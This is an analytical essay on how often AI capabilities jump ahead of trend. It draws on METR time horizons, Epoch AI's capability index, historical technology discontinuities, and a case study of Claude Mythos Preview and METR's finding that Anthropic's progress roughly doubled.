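The trend itself can be fast even when the expected number of jumps is below one. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, they will grow more than 300-fold in three years without any jumps.

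With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Project's simplest model also forecasts a drastic change without any jumps. The model tracks how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI, and assumes that this number minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speed-up at the point where a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Growing from 1 (2 − 1) to 19 (20 − 1) takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

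Jumps can matter even when the expected number is low. In his 2025 update on AI timelines, Greenblatt wrote that most of the ways AI could fully automate AI research and development before 2028 involved a fairly large trend-breaking breakthrough. An unlikely event can account for most of an outcome's probability if it makes the outcome much more likely. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 26%, and that full automation within a few years has a 40% chance after a breakthrough and a 5% chance otherwise (the last two numbers are invented). The total chance of automation is then about 14%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from cases with a breakthrough. Someone who rounded 0.30 expected breakthroughs down to zero would put the chance at 5%.

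The risk can also rise without any change in the breakthrough rate. In 2026 Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Redwood Research's post on the change cites several models in a row that did better than expected, AIs completing software projects that would take people months or years, and the coming increase in training compute. The post doesn't revise the estimate of one massive breakthrough every 10 years.

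## How many jumps does the record show?

Broad measures of AI capability, which go back only to about 2022, show one clear jump of at least six months' progress and one possible jump. The clear one came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. The possible one came with GPT-4. Two earlier jumps were AlexNet and the start of generative pretraining. Scaling alone explains at most one of these four.

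### Has progress sped up?

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI built the last two with a formula like the ECI's. The mathematics index combines FrontierMath with easier competition problems. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, t is time and the other letters are fitted parameters.

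| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once to reasoning models and once to the rest | Level shift, slope change or both |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b free to change once | Constant rate or one slope change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
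| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers almost always fits past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation, which scores each curve on data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error over the following six months. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this through the rest of the record. It selected the curve with the lowest average error. Epoch AI then repeated the comparison with single observations or blocks of data removed, and treated any curve that beat the selected one in at least 5% of these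 trials as roughly as good.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning line and then improved two to three times as fast. In a newer update, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

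The winning curve relies on knowing which models are reasoning models, which no forecaster could have known in June 2024 because none existed yet. The test therefore shows that the split predicts well once reasoning models exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two connected lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Oddly, the whole date interval falls before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

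Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden rise, so the steeper one has to start early to reach the reasoning models' scores. Separate lines can represent one, which is a good reason to prefer them here. Progress may still have sped up before reasoning models arrived.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, showing no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change.

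### Why can't the data separate RLVR from longer reasoning?

Within a few months, developers used much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, trained models to write out their reasoning, and used more computing power for each answer. All three changes are present in nearly every model on the new line and absent from nearly every model on the old line.

If the level shift was six ECI points, RLVR or longer reasoning might have contributed all six, or each might have contributed three. These possibilities fit the data equally well because the chart has no group of models with only one of the changes. Having a single score per model also hides the effect of reasoning time. In data Epoch AI published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 has the same score, 155.55, with no extended thinking as with its maximum setting.

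Turning the reasoning off wouldn't settle the question either, because RLVR and long reasoning make each other more valuable. RLVR teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, by trying different approaches and checking its work. Without that training, a model may gain little from extra time, and a model that has had it may lose much of the benefit when it has to answer at once. There may be no single correct way to divide the gain between the training and the extra time.

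Both the gains and the evidence for them are also concentrated in mathematics and programming. Answers in these subjects are easy to check, which makes the subjects well suited to both RLVR and benchmarks, and developers deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A jump on these three measures is therefore good evidence about checkable work but weaker evidence about work such as legal advice or management.

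### Which advances before 2026 count?

Take six months as a low threshold and two years as a high one.

AlexNet passes both, though on a very short record. In the 2012 ImageNet contest it mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of trend if the error rate falls in a straight line, four if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal rises in a straight line. The logarithm and the reciprocal are more plausible, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But the earlier trend covered only two years, which is too short to tell which shape is right. ImageNet is also only one benchmark, and there was no general index that might have shown whether AI as a whole had jumped.

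There is even less data on generative pretraining. METR's time-horizon record begins in 2019, the year after GPT-1, and the ECI begins later still. Generative pretraining's place on a list of breakthroughs, including the "maybe" in Greenblatt's rate of one per 10 years, depends on what developers later did with it.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest language model of four months earlier. Commenters under *A prior for technological discontinuities* debated whether this was a discontinuity. One said that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law, so any break must have been in spending, not technology. Another replied that several historical discontinuities had also come from sudden spending. A jump caused by spending belongs in a count of jumps from scaling, but both commenters doubted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, because earlier GPT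 models had already set the trend in size and cost.

The distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a large capability step. Epoch AI compared it with the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both cases on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time. It took nearly three years, though, and whether GPT-4 was a jump depends on how we measure it:

- On Epoch AI's extended index, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 and GPT-4, released a year later, scores 125.8. That is a gain of 7.2 points, slightly less than a trend of 8.3 points a year would predict.
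- GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. If rivals were simply following the trend, a lead that long suggests GPT-4 was about ten months ahead.

GPT-4's long lead is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks, because few companies could train such a model in 2023, and slow rivals would also have produced a long lead. GPT-3.5 scored 8.7 points above the best model of seven weeks earlier, so GPT-3.5 might be the jump and GPT-4 the follow-up, but the intervals around the two models' scores are each about 18 points wide. GPT-4 is also the best candidate for a jump from scaling, because OpenAI trained it with far more compute than GPT-3. However, OpenAI did not publish the full training method, and better data and algorithms may have contributed a lot.

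Reasoning models are the clearest case of a jump. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 by definition. o1 scored 142.3, and the table shows how far ahead of trend that was if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on trend.

| Trend used | Points per year | Prediction for o1 | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 133.0 | 19 |
| All models before the bend | 8.3 | 134.1 | 12 |
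| Reasoning models | 14 | 136.9 | 5 |

A forecaster in 2024 could only have used the slower trends, and o1 was at least a year ahead of both. Even at the bottom of its interval, 139.9, o1 was eight months ahead of the 8.3-point trend. Part of this lead comes from the steeper slope, since o1 arrived three months after the first reasoning models. Extrapolating the first four record-setting reasoning models back to September 2024 at 14 points a year gives a starting level of about 138, compared with about 131 on the old trend. The level shift alone therefore equaled roughly a year of progress at the old rate.

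Scores did not jump again in 2025. On that new line, the projected scores were 150.5 for GPT-5 in August and 154.4 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, and the models scored 150.0 and 154.0.

| Candidate | Lead over earlier trend | Six months? | Two years? | From scaling alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 to 6 years, on one contest | Yes | Yes | No, a new method on faster chips |
| Generative pretraining (from 2018) | Not measured | Probably | Unknown | No, a new method that developers then scaled |
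| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2020 to 2023) | None to about 10 months | Unclear | No | Mostly, as far as outsiders know |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 12 to 19 months | Yes | No | No, new training and more computing power per answer |

Reasoning models are hard to classify because developers are now scaling RLVR alongside pretraining, but the 2024 gain came from getting RLVR to work at all. A jump from scaling it further would be a different event, and the record to the end of 2025 contains none.

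The four years of the extended index therefore include either zero or one six-month jump from scaling, depending on whether GPT-4, a poorly measured model from 2023, counts as one. Using the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event to the count, the expected number over the next three years is 0.5/4 × 3, or about 0.4, without GPT-4 (95% range: almost zero to 1.9) and 1.5/4 × 3, or about 1.1, with it (95% range: 0.1 to 3.5).

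The estimate is steadier for two-year jumps. If scaling alone has produced no jump that large since 2012, the same calculation gives about 0.1 expected jumps over three years.

### How often do other technologies jump?

Because there are so few cases in AI, forecasters often look to other technologies. The largest collection is AI Impacts' study of 38 trends, which used thresholds of 10 and 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Its 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one invention can affect several trends.

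*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events behind the large and robust discontinuities, including the nuclear bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

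The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once per thousand years, or 0.003 times in three years. These discontinuities still accounted for, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some records include many quiet centuries.

Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new compound put the record 140 years ahead of that trend. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Reasoning models follow the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Grace calls the link a quick observation that someone should check, but if it's real, a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise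 their estimate of the rate of progress after it.

### Is ten years ahead the same thing in AI?

AI Impacts' rates don't transfer directly to AI because a ten-year discontinuity requires a much larger gain on a fast trend. Before 1943, the brightness of the most intense artificial lights rose by about half a percent a year, so a ten-year discontinuity required a gain of only 5%. The time horizons METR measures have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Ten years at that rate is 28 doublings, which would turn a one-hour horizon into one of about 28,000 years. No model release will do that, so a study with a ten-year threshold would find no jumps in language models, however uneven their progress was.

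Comparisons of scale have the same problem. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of trend. Based on estimates from Ho and colleagues, a surprise fivefold increase in effective compute would put an AI developer about six months ahead of trend.

AI Impacts' study has thin but useful evidence on jumps of less than ten years' progress. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 were so smooth that one point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stands out. The study counts neither that point nor AlexNet, though both would pass a two-year threshold, so we can't use its published totals to estimate the rate of six-month or two-year jumps.

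The number of jumps also depends on the type of measure. Grace found that trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Someone with enough money can simply decide to build a huge ship or do a huge training run. An index of overall capability like the ECI is harder to raise suddenly, because it averages many skills and rises only with the logarithm of compute, so 0.7 is the better comparison for it.

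Some of the historical jumps came from steady progress reaching a threshold. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. All-or-nothing scoring on a benchmark can produce the same effect in AI, but a broad index mostly smooths it out.

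### Do electronic components improve in bursts?

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used a much larger dataset, about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. They examined 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and used a wider set of 204 for forecasting.

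For each capability, M'Hamdi and Jeong found the level that separates the best 1% of each year's products from the rest, and treated the best such level so far as the frontier. An advance is a year in which the frontier improves by more than about 26%, and an episode is an unbroken run of such years. Of 63 episodes, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

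Rare advances at random times would produce much the same pattern, so this is not strong evidence for bursts. In the wider set, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations were advances, or about 11%. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. If all the advances were also the same size, with no smaller gains between them, the first year would supply about 89% of the gain in such windows. The study's figures are lower. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that showing a punctuated process would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events, which they have not made.

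Their forecasting test is more informative. They first predicted advances from four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. They then added 20 facts about the surrounding market, including competition between manufacturers and the number of new products. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the fuller model gave an advance a 20% to 30% chance, one followed only 11% of the time, which is about the overall rate.

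This is a fairly weak warning to AI forecasters about elaborate lists of leading indicators, because the component data had no prices, sales or development budgets. AI forecasters know roughly how much compute developers plan to buy, which should help them more than a count of products in a catalogue.

The 11% rate itself doesn't carry over, because it counts capability steps rather than jumps. METR's time horizons grow by 26% in about six weeks, so every recent year would count as an advance and the recent AI record would be one long episode.

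### What happens when people choose the record after seeing the jump?

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and investigated the ones that seemed promising and had usable data, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, someone from AI Impacts described the result as a series of filters. The 32% figure for trends with a large, robust discontinuity is the share of strong candidates that passed the last filters, not the share of all technologies. Sempere's less selective list gave about 8%.

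The same thing happens when an observer picks a benchmark because it showed a dramatic result. Suppose each of 20 benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a six-month lead by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An observer who reports only that benchmark will appear to have found a jump. Choosing the ECI or another broad index in advance avoids this, although even the ECI gives extra weight to subjects that are easy to test.

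Choosing the date of a bend after seeing the data has a similar effect. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that fitted best, which would look good even if the true trend were straight. The false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations therefore matter, and a test on later data is stronger evidence than a close fit.

Starting the record at AlexNet overstates the rate of breakthroughs because it guarantees that the window contains one. If breakthroughs happen at random, on average once every 10 years, a 13-year window contains an average of 1.3. A window that starts with a breakthrough contains that one plus an average of 1.3 more, which raises the apparent rate from 0.10 a year to 0.18. A forecaster can correct for this by starting in 2012 but leaving AlexNet out of the count. The same correction applies to the end of the window if the forecaster began counting only because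 a new model, such as Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, looked like a jump.

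## Was Claude Mythos Preview a single jump or the start of a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company considered the model's hacking ability dangerous and gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate for a capability jump since the reasoning models of late 2024, but people looking at much the same data disagreed about how far ahead of trend it was.

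### Five months ahead, or eight and a half?

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes the AECI dataset as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the AECI to the public ECI, so points on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its frontier models, up to and including Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above:

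Mythos Preview: 5.8 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months ahead

Opus 4.7: 1.0 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 0.9 months ahead

Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 to be within the error bars of the old trend. The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it.

Anthropic had also estimated how much faster its scores were rising. It split the scores at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The forecasting post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives this ratio for two different split points.

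| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The second estimate rests on very little data, since only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. The post gives their scores as about 153 and 161, read from Anthropic's chart. A gain of eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

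The "over eight months" in the post's title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28, which gives 8.6 months of progress. Two months of progress were due anyway, so the lead over trend is 6.6 months. The post's chart reading gives a smaller lead of about four months, because eight points at 15.7 points a year is about six months of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also got about six months of progress in two months from the chart in the Opus 4.7 card.

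### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the whole field?

Anthropic's line contains only its own models, and a company that had fallen behind could leap above such a line just by catching up.

To compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, which put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and reaches almost 160 by April 2026, so Mythos Preview was only about a month ahead of the field, if the conversion is right. Its converted score may be slightly too high, because Todd had heard that Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would inflate its scores. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus used Naam's chart to argue that the model wasn't far off trend on the broader measure.

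The AECI and the converted score use the same data from Anthropic, as a commenter under Todd's post pointed out. They differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos Preview with. Opus 4.6's public score supports this explanation. At 155.55, it was nearly two points below the line for reasoning models, which put Opus 4.6 about a month and a half behind the field. Some of Mythos Preview's lead over earlier Claude models therefore probably came from catching up with the field.

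### Exploits and long tasks

The strongest evidence for a jump comes from computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index using a version of the ECI method. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

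The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger at this than an early checkpoint that some testers had used. The early checkpoint did score close to GPT-5.5, so some sceptics were partly right to argue that the two models were about equally good. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference until harder ones came out.

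The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

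METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This is the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR cautioned that results there are noisy, as *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* noted. Predictions based on the AECI had been higher. Todd predicted about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted 87, well above METR's interval.

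We can convert Mythos Preview's 16 hours into months ahead of trend as we did for Opus 4.6, by assuming that Opus 4.5 was on trend four and a half months earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches 11 hours in April 2026, so Mythos Preview was 2.3 months ahead. It was 5.7 months ahead of the slower trend since 2019, and almost exactly on the faster trend since 2024. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar in any case, and that the model's results at an 80% success rate are much less dramatic.

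With a threshold of six months, the measures give different verdicts:

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | A six-month jump? |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, using Anthropic's fitted line | 5.1 | No |
| AECI, using the 4.28-times speed-up | 6.6 | Yes |
| Public ECI, using Naam's converted score | About 1 | No |
| Exploit development | 7 (3 to 13) | Yes |
| 50% time horizon, doubling every 131 days | 2.3 (−1.6 to 10) | No |

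The AECI result is also close. Six months of progress at 13.6 points a year is 6.8 points, and Mythos Preview missed that threshold by one point, a difference that Anthropic treated as noise for Opus 4.7. The public ECI best fits the definition of a capability jump because it covers the whole field and many skills, and Mythos Preview falls well short on it. But Naam's score is an unofficial conversion, so that result is less certain than it looks.

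### What could have produced the gain?

One explanation is a larger pretraining run. Greenblatt expected that the new generation of models, including Mythos, owed much of its improvement to bigger or better pretraining. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a model about five times as large. On the estimates from Ho and colleagues, a developer needs about four times the effective compute expected on trend to get five months ahead, so a larger run could account for the whole lead on the AECI. (Outside estimates of the compute that Anthropic used are speculative.)

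Opus 4.7 gives this explanation some support. Anthropic released it in the same month as Mythos Preview, but it stayed close to the old trend. Leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models, so size is an obvious difference between the two. If a new training method had been responsible, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic had done most of its training before the method was ready.

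Beren Millidge thinks RLVR on security tasks explains the most dramatic gains, though he has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative. Hacking suits RLVR very well because open-source software offers an enormous variety of targets, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one. Models also needed some successes to learn from, and by then they could program well enough to achieve them. Millidge agrees that Mythos Preview was probably a much larger model, but he expects pretraining to produce broad, modest gains and RLVR to produce large ones on whatever the developer chooses to train.

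The pattern of results fits, since the model improved most on security, a good deal on software engineering and less in most other areas. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the interval for exploit development (3 to 13 months) easily includes the five-month lead on the AECI.

Millidge's account can also be tested. If the environments matter more than the size of the model, smaller models trained on similar environments should catch up, and he expected open models to do so within a year. Claude Opus 4.8 had not caught up by June. On CyScenarioBench, a test of end-to-end attacks, it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence against Millidge's account, because Anthropic may have chosen not to give Opus 4.8 the same security training.

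After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It didn't publish the details because it considered them too sensitive, and it admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

There is good reason to believe the part about AI help. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Mythos Preview couldn't have helped invent the methods used to train it. Its developers had Opus 4.6 at best, and in February staff's median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Even these figures are probably too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called it very unlikely that AI help was worth as much as having everyone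 work four times as fast. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times because research also needs compute.

The three main explanations can all be partly true. Researchers might have found a better way to pretrain a larger model, and Anthropic might then have trained that model on security tasks. But the explanations have different implications for later models. An unusually large training run produces gains earlier than the ordinary trend would have. If Anthropic can't keep increasing the size of its runs at the same rate, its lead over that trend will stay constant or shrink. A research advance could have the same one-off effect, or it could open a line of work that keeps producing gains.

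### How can later models settle the question?

A single jump and the start of a faster trend can look identical when a model is released. We can tell them apart later by checking whether the best models improve at the old rate or keep moving further above the old trend line.

The table shows how far the best model would be above Anthropic's old trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year, in three scenarios. The faster rate is 1.9 times the old one, a multiple taken from METR's later estimate for the period since October 2025. At that rate, the gap widens by about one point each month (0.9 × 13.6 / 12).

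| Date | Level shift at Mythos Preview | Faster growth from October 2025, no jump | Level shift at Mythos Preview, then faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| April 2027 | 5.8 | 18.4 | 18.0 |

In April 2026, a single jump and a faster trend are almost indistinguishable. Growth at the faster rate since October would have put a new model 6.1 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, so it may not have been a jump at all.

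Opus 4.6's score in February is some evidence that growth did not speed up in October. If it had, the score should have been about four points above the old line, but Anthropic's scores appeared to follow a straight line until Mythos Preview. This evidence is limited because Anthropic included Opus 4.6 when fitting the line, which pulled the line towards that score.

By October 2026 the level-shift scenario is more than six points below the other two, a larger difference than Mythos Preview's original lead. Only models at the frontier are useful for this test. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and didn't move the frontier, so its return to the old line isn't evidence against a slope change. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored higher than Mythos Preview, though only modestly on security benchmarks. It came out just two months later, too soon to learn much from it, since the old rate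 would give a gain of 2.3 AECI points in that time and the faster rate 4.3.

The case for a faster trend depends heavily on the internal models that thezvi pointed to, and METR is the main outside organization that has examined their scores.

### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

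Anthropic provided METR with benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests. The Indian Express reported that the data covered three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

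METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and concluded overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some disagreement remained within METR's team, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

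Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. This is some evidence that the trend became steeper. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, each newer model would have pulled the estimated speed-up down towards one.

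METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* noted METR's warning that this figure was uncertain. If it is right, AI help accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, from 1 to 1.9 times its old rate, and without that help the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Most of the help came from AI models assisting human researchers, with few contributions from AI working alone.

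The 80% figure describes October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which people made the important advances. Human research may therefore have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have sustained it.

METR (2026) had noted in July that working out how much progress comes from AI requires estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed. Outsiders can't check most of the argument behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

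In evidence that Anthropic did not redact, staff using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

### How much of the doubling is Mythos itself?

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that METR's test scores could show a one-time jump plus a smaller increase in the rate of progress. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Once Ord allows for that gain, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

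A rough calculation gives a similar result. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate puts the best model 12.2 points above the old line after a year. If 5.8 of those points are a one-off gain from Mythos Preview, the other 6.4 come from growth at about 1.5 times the old rate.

METR's finding about compute is compatible with Ord's view, because a company's training compute can grow steadily while the size of its largest model rises in steps. A new, larger tier of model would be one of those steps.

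Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the main part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and METR reported that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This is a fair reply, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the point in dispute. METR also reran the analysis with different statistical methods, different sets of benchmarks and particular models left out, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about two. Those checks make a statistical accident less likely, but they can't rule out Ord's explanation, because a larger model raises scores on most benchmarks at once.

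Anthropic's acceleration may also partly reflect catching up. It looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies, which could mean that Anthropic had been behind or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up, and that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and came away convinced.

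Mythos Preview was probably both a single jump and the start of a faster trend. It put Anthropic a few months ahead of its own earlier trend, and the company's underlying rate of progress also rose, probably to between 1.4 and 2 times the old rate. Reasoning models followed the same pattern in 2024. The evidence that progress sped up across the whole field is weaker, since METR studied only one company.

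### What does this do to the count?

Mythos Preview does not count as a jump on a broad index with a six-month threshold. With a three-month threshold, it would count as one jump on the AECI but not on the public index. Its gain is not close to two years on any of these measures. The exploit development result is important for security, but the skill is too narrow for it to count as a jump in AI as a whole.

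The slope change matters more for future counts. Against Anthropic's old trend line, the best model would be about 11 months ahead by October 2026 and a year ahead by mid-November. The same models are on trend if the line bends in October 2025.

On the steeper trend, a model would also need a larger gain to count as the next jump. At 1.9 times the old rate, six months of progress is about 13 AECI points instead of 7. Mythos Preview beat the old trend by 5.8 points, and a model that beat the new trend by the same margin would be less than three months ahead of it.

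Mythos Preview counts as a gain from scaling only if its main cause was a larger pretraining run or more RLVR, rather than a new method. By METR's account, most of the later speed-up doesn't count as a gain from scaling, because it came from AI-assisted research rather than faster growth in compute.

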